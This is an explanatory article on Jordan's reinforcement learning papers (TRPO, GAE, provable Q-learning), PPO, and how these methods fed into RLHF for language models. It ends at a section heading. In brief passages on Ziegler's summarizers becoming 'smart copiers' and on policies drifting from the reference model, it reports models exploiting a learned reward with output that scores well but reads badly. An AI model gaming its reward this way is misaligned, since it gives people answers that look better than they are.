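# Michael I. Jordan's work on reinforcement learning, from TRPO to provable Q-learning

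## The learning problem and Jordan's part in the papers

Michael I. Jordan is an American statistician and computer scientist. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a research scientist in Paris at Inria, France's national institute for computing research. He is known mostly for his work in statistical machine learning, especially variational methods for approximate inference, helping to popularize Bayesian networks, and latent Dirichlet allocation, a model that finds the topics in a collection of documents. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, is a smaller part of his work, but researchers have widely used three papers on it that he co-wrote between 2015 and 2018.

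Two of the papers are about training neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) works out how far a learning program can safely change its behaviour at each update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (GAE; Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) develops a steadier way to judge which actions deserve credit for a reward. Both methods led to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers later used to train language models on human preferences. The remaining paper, *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Jordan, 2018), is purely theoretical. It proves that a form of Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, explores efficiently when there are a finite number of states and actions.

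### A robot with two states

A simple example is a farm robot that is always either at the dock or in the field. At the dock it can stay, which earns a reward of 1, or go to the field, which earns nothing. In the field it can only pick fruit and drive back to the dock. This earns 8 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is 4. The states, the actions, and the probabilities for the next state and reward make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

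The robot's *policy*, written π(a|s), is the probability that it takes each action a in each state s. Suppose it starts by flipping a coin at the dock. It then receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *return* is their sum. A *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later rewards, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … This example uses γ = 0.5, far lower than most practical values, to keep the arithmetic short.

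The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state, and the *Q-function* gives the expected return from a state after a particular first action. For the coin-flipping robot they satisfy four equations:

- V(field) = 4 + 0.5 × V(dock)
- Q(dock, stay) = 1 + 0.5 × V(dock)
- Q(dock, go) = 0 + 0.5 × V(field)
- V(dock) = 0.5 × Q(dock, stay) + 0.5 × Q(dock, go)

The solution is V(dock) = 2.4 and V(field) = 5.2. At the dock, Q is 2.2 for staying and 2.6 for going. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V, or how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Going has an advantage of +0.2 and staying has −0.2, so the robot should go more often.

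Deciding how much more often to go requires a slope. If p is the probability of going, solving the same equations gives V(dock) = 4(1 + p)/(2 + p), which rises at a rate of 0.64 when p is 0.5. That rate is the *policy gradient*, which gives the direction in which changing the policy's parameters improves expected return, and how steeply. The robot's policy has one parameter, but a neural network policy has thousands or more, usually written together as θ. Nobody has a formula for the value of a neural network policy, so the learner has to estimate the gradient from sampled behaviour.

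Schulman (2016), in *Optimizing Expectations*, his doctoral thesis, shows why this is possible at all. The probability of a whole run is a long product, in which some factors come from the policy and the rest from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish when one differentiates. In terms of advantages, and with the discount included, what remains is

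g = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where E is the average over runs and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action likelier. In words, the learner makes each action more probable if it did better than average and less probable if it did worse. It never needs to know how the environment works.

These methods are *model-free*, meaning that the robot adjusts its policy or its values directly. A model-based robot would first estimate that trips succeed half the time, and then plan from that estimate. Q-learning is also model-free, but it has no separate policy to adjust. It keeps a table of Q estimates, and after each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state.

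### Noise, step size and exploration

The true advantage of going is 0.2, but the robot can't learn that from a single trip. Even if we count everything after it gets back to the dock at its average value, a good trip yields a return of 4.6 and an empty one 0.6. Against V(dock) = 2.4, these look like advantages of +2.2 and −1.8. The robot would need about 400 trips to bring the standard error of its average down to 0.1, half the true advantage. The noise is worse in longer tasks, because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of all the actions before and after it. GAE reduces this noise but adds some bias, meaning error that does not average out with more data.

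Noise becomes dangerous when steps are large. If the first few trips happen to be empty, the estimated gradient points towards staying, and a big update might cut p from 0.5 to 0.01. The robot then visits the field about once in a hundred decisions and collects almost no data that could correct the error. In ordinary supervised learning a bad update does not change the training data, but here, as Schulman stresses, the data depend strongly on the current policy. He lists two practical problems with the plain policy gradient method that closely match this example: no single step size works for all of training, and the policy often settles too early on nearly fixed, mediocre behaviour.

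The gradient itself is no help in choosing the step. Schulman and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small step along it will improve the true return, but that this gives no guidance on how large a step one can take. TRPO therefore limits how much the policy may change, and it measures change by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At a given state it is

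KL(old ‖ new) = Σₐ π_old(a|s) · ln[ π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s) ]

Changing the robot's chance of going from 50 to 60 per cent gives a divergence of 0.02, while the disastrous change to 1 per cent gives 1.61. A cap on the divergence defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one that estimates made with it still hold.

The Q-learning paper takes up a separate problem, exploration. Suppose the robot's Q estimates start at zero and it always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it happens to stay first, it earns 1, the estimate for staying rises above zero, and it never goes to the field. A common fix, called ε-greedy exploration, is to act at random a small fraction of the time. That would work at this dock. But if reaching the reward took twenty correct choices in a row, with two actions at each, a robot choosing at random would succeed about once in a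 million attempts. Jin and colleagues note that Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

They measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total expected reward that a learner gives up, over all its episodes so far, compared with following the best policy from the start. The farm robot's best policy is always to go, which is worth 2.67 from the dock against 2.40 for the coin flip. A robot that started afresh from the dock a hundred times and never learned would have a regret of about 27, and the figure would go on rising in a straight line. For a robot that learns, the line bends. (Jin and colleagues use episodes of fixed length and no discount, but the sum has the same form.)

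TRPO and GAE do not solve the exploration problem. Policies that act with some randomness explore a little, which Schulman counts as an advantage, but he adds that they explore poorly in many problems. The Q-learning paper gives a guarantee on exploration, but only for problems small enough to fit in a table, so the three papers do not form a single method.

### Who did what

John Schulman is the first author of both 2015 papers, and Pieter Abbeel is the last. Jordan is fourth of five on each, after Sergey Levine and Philipp Moritz, whose order differs between the papers. All five were then at Berkeley. Jordan is the last of four authors on the Q-learning paper. Its title page lists Chi Jin, of Berkeley, and Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, of Microsoft Research, as equal contributors. Sébastien Bubeck, also of Microsoft Research, is third.

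The best evidence of Jordan's part in TRPO and GAE is Schulman's thesis, which has a chapter on each. In the acknowledgements, Schulman writes that he did all of the work with his adviser, Abbeel, and calls Levine and Moritz his "closest collaborators" on the main part of it. He thanks Jordan, along with Stuart Russell and Joan Bruna, for serving on his examination and thesis committees and for "many insightful conversations". The acknowledgements describe Jordan more as a committee member than as a daily collaborator.

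Schulman did not mention Jordan when he told Kara Manke, in an interview for Berkeley, how he came to reinforcement learning. He had entered the university as a neuroscience student and did his last laboratory rotation with Abbeel, whose work on helicopter control and towel-folding robots won him over. After a few robotics projects, he decided that each demonstration took too much hand engineering. Deep learning was producing good results in computer vision at the time, and he concluded that reinforcement learning was the way to bring it to robots.

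None of this shows that Jordan's contribution was small. Schulman and colleagues do not say in the TRPO paper which author did what, and Moritz does not seem to have published an account. A proof, an objection or a good reference can matter a great deal to a paper without appearing in its acknowledgements. But it would be wrong to call TRPO or GAE Jordan's algorithm, because they are Schulman's doctoral work under Abbeel, and Jordan's share as a co-author is unclear. There is even less information about his role in the Q-learning paper. Machine learning papers often list the senior researcher last, so Jordan's position may reflect supervision, but author order is weak evidence.

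Jordan's recent public statements do not settle the matter either. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) discusses language models but not reinforcement learning. He places the models in the machine learning tradition of adjusting parameters by gradients. He argues that such a model can be understood at least as well as a "collectivist" artifact, made from the contributions of a vast number of people, as by comparing it to a single person. He would rather see AI become an engineering discipline that takes markets and incentives seriously than pursue artificial general intelligence, which he dismisses as "a PR term" in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026).

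### PEGASUS and other earlier work

Jordan had worked on reinforcement learning for two decades before TRPO. In 1994 he, Tommi Jaakkola and Satinder Singh published a proof that Q-learning converges. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper with Moldovan, Levine and Abbeel on "optimism-driven exploration" in robotics, so he had worked on exploration before the later paper on provable Q-learning. His earlier work most relevant to TRPO is PEGASUS, a policy search method he published in 2000 with his doctoral student Andrew Ng.

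PEGASUS reduces the effect of luck when policies are compared. Suppose we test whether the farm robot does better by always going or by flipping a coin, and run each policy on its own series of days. If one series happens to contain more good trips, the worse policy may score higher. Ng and Jordan drew the random numbers once, in advance, and reused them for every policy, so both versions of the robot face the same list of good and empty trips. The estimated return then becomes a fixed function of the policy's parameters, which standard optimisation methods can maximise. Statisticians call this *common random numbers*. It works because the variance of the difference between two estimated returns, X and Y, is Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y). When shared luck moves both returns in the same direction, the covariance is positive and much of the noise cancels.

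In a set of teaching slides, Schulman and Abbeel explain the idea with the example of a helicopter flying in random wind. The effects of different policy parameters are easier to compare if every trial has the same pattern of wind. Schulman and Abbeel also note that an experimenter can often control only the randomness in the policy. Real wind can't be reproduced exactly, so the full benefit requires a simulator.

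TRPO has a variant for that situation, which returns the simulator to a chosen state, tries several actions from there, and follows each with a short run to estimate its Q-value. Schulman and colleagues use the same sequence of random numbers in every run from a given state, which they say greatly reduces the variance of the differences between the Q-values. They cite Ng and Jordan for a discussion of the technique. This citation is the clearest written link between Jordan's earlier research and TRPO, but it concerns only how one version of the algorithm collects its samples. The trust region itself builds on separate work by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

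## Trust Region Policy Optimization and its simplification, PPO

TRPO begins with an exact formula for how much better one policy is than another, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. If η is a policy's expected return, then

η(new) = η(old) + E_new[ Σₜ γᵗ · A_old(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The average is over runs of the new policy, using the old policy's advantages. An action's advantage is, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. To prove the result, we add these up along a run. Every value except the first cancels, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

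To check this with the farm robot, suppose it stops flipping a coin at the dock and always goes to the field. Going has an advantage of 0.2, and the field offers only one action, so the advantage there is zero. The robot is now at the dock every second step, so with γ = 0.5 its discounted visits there total 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33. The gain is 1.33 × 0.2 = 0.27, and the return rises from 2.40 to 2.67.

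To use the formula, however, the learner must know how often the new policy will visit each state, and all its data come from the old policy. TRPO therefore works with a *surrogate objective* L, which keeps the old policy's visits:

L(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

where ρ_old(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s. The coin-flipping robot makes 1.6 discounted visits to the dock, so L predicts a gain of 0.32 from always going, which is too high. For a small change the error almost disappears. If the chance of going rises from 50 to 60 per cent, L predicts a gain of 0.064 and the true gain is 0.062.

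### How wrong the surrogate can be

Kakade and Langford had already bounded this error for one kind of update, in which the new policy is a mixture that mostly follows the old one. Neural network policies do not change in that way. The main theoretical result of Schulman and colleagues extends the bound to any two policies that choose actions at random:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C · KLmax(old ‖ new), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

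KLmax is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest advantage, ignoring its sign. (The version of June 2015 has a 2 where the final version has a 4.)

In the proof, both policies run with the same random numbers, so that in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, and the surrogate correctly counts the effect of that first different action. The surrogate is wrong only when the policies disagree at least twice, so its error grows with α². Summing the discounted error over time gives the bound 4εγα²/(1 − γ)². The last step replaces α² with the KL divergence, which is at least as large.

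Maximising the right-hand side, M, therefore can't make the policy worse. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the divergence is zero and M equals η(old), so the maximum of M is at least η(old). The true return of the policy that reaches this maximum is at least as high as M. For the robot, C is 1.6 and M peaks when the chance of going is about 60 per cent. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.031 there, about half the true gain.

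### From the theorem to an algorithm

In realistic problems, C is so large that each policy update must be very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. Even in the most favourable case, a coin-flip policy whose two actions have advantages of +1 and −1 in every state, M peaks when the better action's probability rises from 50 to about 50.13 per cent. A learner would need a fresh batch of data for each such step.

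Schulman and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a limit, maximising L while keeping the divergence below a fixed δ. They set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments, which would let the coin-flip policy move to about 57 per cent. That divergence is about 3,000 times larger than the one the penalty would produce. They also limit the average divergence over the states visited, because limiting it in every state would require too many constraints. Finally, the theorem assumes exact advantages, while the algorithm uses estimates. For these reasons, the guarantee of improvement does not cover TRPO as people run it.

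To estimate L from old data, the learner weights each sampled action by the ratio r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), so an action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. In the first of the update's two stages, the learner approximates L by a linear function with gradient g, and the divergence by a quadratic, ½xᵀFx, where x is the change in the parameters and F, the *Fisher information matrix*, holds the second derivatives of the divergence. The best direction is then F⁻¹g. For a network with 33,500 parameters, F has more than a billion entries, but the *conjugate gradient* method can approximate the direction using only products of F with vectors, without storing F. Ten rounds were enough, and computing the products on a tenth of the data kept the amount of computation close to that of an ordinary gradient.

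In the second stage, the learner scales the step so that the approximate divergence equals δ. It then shrinks the step, if necessary, until the actual surrogate improves and the actual divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this *line search*, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

Kakade had already proposed the direction F⁻¹g as the *natural policy gradient*, which multiplies it by a fixed step size. If the gradient doubles, the step doubles too, and the divergence roughly quadruples. TRPO rescales every step so that the policy changes by about the same amount whether the gradient is large or small.

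### Swimming, hopping, walking and Atari

The first experiments used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Their policies were small neural networks with 364 to 8,206 parameters, and the reward was mainly for moving forward. Schulman and colleagues ran each method five times. Both variants of TRPO learned all three gaits. The *single path* variant learns from ordinary runs, while *vine* restarts the simulator from chosen states. The natural gradient method learned the swimming gait but never produced a hop or a walk that moved forward, even with the best of several step sizes.

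This is good evidence for rescaling the steps, because the natural gradient differed from single-path TRPO only in how it set the step size. It is less certain that the average divergence is a fair substitute for the maximum. The two gave similar results, but the maximum was practical only for balancing a pole on a cart, where the policy had six parameters.

On Atari games, where the policy saw only the screen, the results were mixed. These are the scores next to those of deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate Q-values:

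| Game | Deep Q-learning | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 1,425.2 | 859.5 |
| Breakout | 168 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 470 | 534.6 | 430.8 |
| Pong | 20 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,908.6 | 788.4 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 568.4 | 450.2 |

Each TRPO figure comes from a single run of about 30 hours, and Schulman and colleagues warn that scores vary substantially from run to run. Any one comparison is therefore weak evidence, except perhaps the large gaps on Q\*bert, Breakout and Beam Rider. A third method, which trained a network to imitate a slow planning program, beat both variants or tied with them to within a rounding error on every game. The table does support the modest claim that one general method could learn both to walk and to play games from images.

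### PPO's clipped objective

Two years later Schulman, by then at OpenAI, published a simpler method with four colleagues there. Jordan was not among them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, complain that TRPO is relatively complicated, and that it does not work with networks that contain random noise or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. PPO does without the matrix F and the explicit limit. It puts the restraint into the objective itself:

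L_clip = E_old[ min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

Here r is again the ratio of new to old probability, A is the estimated advantage, and "clip" means that a ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. (In this formula ε is the width of the range, typically 0.2, and no longer the largest advantage.)

Going to the field has an advantage of 0.2 and an old probability of 0.5. If the new probability is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective for that action is 0.24. At 0.8 the ratio is 1.6 and the objective would be 0.32, but clipping holds it at 0.24, so the learner gains nothing by raising the probability beyond 0.6. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the probability has fallen to 0.3, the ratio is 0.6, the clipped term is 0.16 and the unclipped term is 0.12. The objective uses the smaller, unclipped term, which still changes with the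 probability, so the learner can correct the mistake.

This needs only ordinary gradients and a few changed lines in a standard program. It also lets the learner go over each batch of data several times (ten in the MuJoCo experiments), whereas plain policy gradient methods use each batch once. On seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than random on one task. PPO also beat TRPO on almost all of these tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30, but at the end of training a rival algorithm, ACER, led in 28 and PPO in 19.

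Unlike TRPO, PPO sets no firm limit on how far an update can move the policy. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large. Once a ratio has overshot the clipping range in the favourable direction, that sample's gradient is zero, so it does not pull the ratio back, and other samples in the batch may push it further. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes clipping as neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee. Many implementations also stop reusing a batch when the measured divergence grows too large, a cruder safeguard that *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) includes in its theory.

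### Is the trust region what makes these methods work?

In 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning, which had published TRPO ten years earlier, gave the paper an honourable mention in its *Test of Time Award*, naming Jordan and his four co-authors. Two papers at the 2025 conference gave conflicting evidence on whether the trust region explains the method's success.

Doubts had begun earlier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO program contained nine details that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested both algorithms with and without these extras, training at least 80 agents for each figure:

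| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extras mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and most of PPO's lead came from them. Engstrom and colleagues also conclude that clipping is unnecessary for good performance. Their Humanoid results support this, but on Walker2d the version without clipping did clearly worse than full PPO. Their tuning also gave that version learning rates five to eight times lower, which probably kept its steps small without clipping. In their Humanoid measurements, PPO's ratios regularly went outside the clipping range, yet the average KL divergence stayed within the limit they had set for TRPO. So PPO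 did have a trust region of sorts, but clipping alone did not create it.

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the solution to TRPO's approximate problem always lies at the edge of the trust region. The algorithm therefore attempts the largest step allowed, although the theory guarantees improvement only for small steps. They attribute the success of TRPO and PPO to the *critic*, the learned value function used to evaluate the policy's actions. A plain policy gradient program usually updates its critic once per batch, compared with 5 to 80 times for common TRPO programs and 320 times for PPO with its usual settings.

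To test this, Wang and colleagues left the plain policy gradient unchanged and trained only its critic for longer. With 50 or more critic updates per batch, the policy gradient matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on the two most complex, Ant and Humanoid, over five runs each. But PPO's default settings were unsuitable for Ant and Humanoid, and Wang and colleagues show that it improves a good deal with larger minibatches and fewer passes over the data. They also acknowledge that clipping is useful because it lets the learner update the policy many times on one batch.

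A better critic is a convincing explanation for much of the gap between PPO and the plain method. It can't explain why TRPO beat the natural gradient in 2015, because single-path TRPO took its Q-values directly from the rewards in each run and trained no critic. The plain method also took small steps in the 2025 experiments. It made one policy update per batch, and Wang and colleagues' measurements on Hopper show that its ratios stayed inside PPO's clipping range. The experiments show that a learner taking such small steps does not need an explicit limit, but they do not test larger policy changes.

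The best evidence on that comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, the other paper at the 2025 conference. Their method, SPO, replaces clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1:

r · A − |A| · (r − 1)²/(2ε)

For the robot's trip to the field, this peaks at a ratio of 1.2, as before, but then falls instead of staying flat. At a ratio of 1.6 it has dropped from 0.22 to 0.14, so maximizing it moves the ratio of a policy that has overshot back toward 1.2.

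Xie and colleagues then deepened the policy networks from three layers to seven and left all other settings alone. PPO's return dropped on all six simulated robot tasks. On one task it fell from 5,323 to 1,003, and the average distance of PPO's ratios from 1 peaked at 548. SPO's return on that task fell only from 4,911 to 4,673, and it kept the average distance below 0.2 on all six tasks. One would expect this if the trust region matters, although PPO might have done better with settings chosen for deep networks. With three layers, PPO still did better than SPO on three of the six tasks. On another, PPO's return was only 6 per cent below SPO's even though the average distance exceeded 2,500, so leaving the trust region seems risky but does not always lower the return much.

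More recent work is mostly about what form the limit should take. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best policy when the ratios must stay within fixed bounds. It attributes PPO's success to an objective that moves the ratios towards roughly that solution and then stops. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) replaces KL divergence in TRPO with another distance measure and gets higher scores on all five control tasks it reports, with nine runs each. KL divergence may therefore be a convenient choice more than an essential one.

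For robots in simulation, some restraint on the policy seems necessary when the learner reuses its data heavily, but it need not come from TRPO's constraint or PPO's clipping. Wang and colleagues rightly limit their claim to continuous control, since *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that methods without a trust region collapsed in language-model training even at very small learning rates.

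## Generalized Advantage Estimation and the training of language models

TRPO and PPO control how far the policy moves, but the learner still needs an estimate of each action's advantage. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) computes one from a critic V, starting with the critic's error at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic is exact, the average of δₜ over the possible next states is the true advantage. If it isn't, its mistakes go straight into the estimate. One can rely on the critic less by counting k of the rewards that actually followed, and using the critic's value only for the state after that. GAE is a weighted average of these estimates for every k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. The average simplifies to

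Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a task has three steps and a reward only at the end, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The critic values the three states at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and γ is 1. The errors are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, since nothing follows the last step. At λ = 0.95 the first action's advantage is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.2 = 0.47. A second run might pass through the same states and fail at the end, which would make the last error −0.8:

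| λ | First-step advantage, run succeeds | First-step advantage, run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0, the first action's estimated advantage is 0.1 either way, because the estimate uses only the critic's values for the first two states. This estimate has little noise, but if the critic's 0.6 for the second state is wrong, averaging over more runs will not remove the error. At λ = 1, the critic's later values cancel, which leaves the final reward minus 0.5. An error in the 0.5 does not bias the gradient, because the same number is subtracted for every action the policy might take in the first state. But the estimate varies by a full point depending on what happens later. Values of λ between 0 and 1 give less noise than λ = 1 but add some bias.

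Lowering the discount γ also reduces variance but adds bias, and Schulman and colleagues use it this way in the GAE paper even when the goal is to maximize the undiscounted total reward. A γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, because it gives less weight to delayed rewards, whereas a λ below 1 biases it only if the critic is wrong. This probably explains why the best λ in their experiments was well below the best γ.

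"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" credits the formula to Kimura and Kobayashi (1998) and Wawrzyński (2009), who used it in methods that learn online, and presents only its analysis as new. That analysis lets GAE work with a wider range of algorithms, including TRPO, which learns from large batches.

### Running and standing up

Schulman and colleagues used TRPO for all the policy updates and a similar trust region to train the critic. They updated the policy before the critic, because a critic that had already overfitted the new batch could make every δ zero, and the policy would then learn nothing.

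Values of λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, tested over 21 random seeds. A harder task used a simulated two-legged robot in three dimensions, with 33 numbers describing its state and 10 motorised joints. Over nine trials the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99, and after 1,000 updates the robot could run quickly and stably. This took about 5.8 days of simulated time, or two hours on a 16-core computer. A four-legged robot also did best at λ = 0.96, in a smaller comparison with five runs per setting.

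When the two-legged robot had to stand up from lying on its back, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well, and both beat training without a critic, so the benefit came from the critic and not from an intermediate λ. All these experiments used TRPO and varied only the advantage estimate, so they are evidence about how to set λ, not about whether the whole method beats other methods. Schulman and colleagues found λ = 0 too biased to work well, but acknowledged that other researchers had made one-step methods work on smaller control problems.

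### From robots to text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from people's comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network r to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

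P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. A policy then learned to maximise r. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it would be hard to write a reward by hand.

Christiano and colleagues trained the robots with TRPO, using γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.97. TRPO itself has no λ, so this is almost certainly GAE's, although they cite only the TRPO paper. They trained the Atari players with a different policy gradient method. They chose policy gradients because the learned reward keeps changing during training. For the same reason, they changed one of TRPO's usual settings, adding a bonus for randomness so that the policy would keep exploring.

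Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, replaced TRPO with PPO, and set γ to 1. With 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Summarization was less successful. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers". Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have used it as a quick check for accuracy.

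### InstructGPT, step by step

OpenAI extended this method to general instruction following with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Training started from GPT-3 and had three stages.

In the first, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned GPT-3 later served as the *reference model*.

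In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings. Its loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the logistic function. This is again the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time for labellers whose rankings were not in its training data, while two labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

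The third stage is reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word. When the answer is complete, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

reward = r(prompt, answer) − β · log[ π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ], with β = 0.02

If the current policy is 22,000 times more likely than the reference model to write an answer, the penalty reduces that answer's reward by 0.2. Averaged over answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models.

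GAE then divides the credit among the tokens, without discounting later rewards. The critic is another model with 6 billion parameters, which starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer.

Finally, PPO updates the policy with a clipping range of 0.2. The learner goes through each batch of 512 answers once, in eight parts, so clipping can only take effect after the first part.

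Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, but the comparison starts afresh with the next batch. A token whose probability rose by 20 per cent in every batch would be about 95 times more likely after 25 batches, without ever leaving the clipping range. The KL penalty limits this total drift by always comparing the policy with the same reference model. This is needed because the reward model is reliable only for text like its training data, and a policy that moves far enough can produce answers that score well but read badly.

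In 85 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3 had example answers in its prompt. These figures reflect the whole training pipeline, in which imitation alone improved on GPT-3 and PPO brought a further gain. The version called InstructGPT also kept training on GPT-3's original data, because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

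### Jordan's papers on human feedback

In 2023 Jordan co-wrote two papers about the method used to train InstructGPT, both with Banghua Zhu as first author and Jiantao Jiao as last. He had no part in InstructGPT itself.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study what happens when a policy always picks the answer its reward model scores highest. Suppose people have compared answers A and B a thousand times, but compared C only once, with A, and preferred C. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, gives C the highest score the model allows, so the policy always chooses C. More comparisons of A with B do not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems the policy's expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more, however many comparisons people collect.

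Their remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging a policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the data. C then scores badly until people have compared it more often. If the data cover the good answers well enough, the shortfall under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty like InstructGPT's can serve the same purpose in practice, which would give the KL term a theoretical justification. However, the proofs assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, and real reward models are more complex.

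They also found that InstructGPT uses rankings somewhat inefficiently. Its training method for the reward model splits a ranking of nine answers into 36 pairs and treats each as a separate comparison. This method converges to the right reward, but fitting the whole ranking at once gives a less noisy estimate from the same data, provided that people's choices follow the standard statistical model of rankings.

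The other paper replaces PPO. If the advantages are fixed, one can write down the policy that best balances them against the KL penalty: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(A/β) and rescales. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, train the model directly towards this target. Leaving out the rescaling, which they argue is close to 1, their loss is

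( log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) − A(s, a)/β )²

With β = 0.1, the value they used, a token with an advantage of 0.05 should become e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as in the reference model. If the probability rises above that, the squared error pulls it back. APA uses no ratios or clipping, but it still gets its advantages from GAE, eight years after Jordan's paper on it.

Zhu and colleagues compared APA with PPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on questions and answers from StackExchange, and on three smaller models trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. APA reached higher rewards from the same amount of data and stayed about as close to the reference model. PPO's rewards sometimes fell late in training, mostly on the smaller models. The PPO runs largely used a standard program's default settings, though. Without its KL penalty, PPO learned about as fast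 as APA but drifted further from the reference model. APA did much worse when trained on a fixed dataset, with no fresh answers from the current policy.

### Training without reinforcement learning, or without a critic

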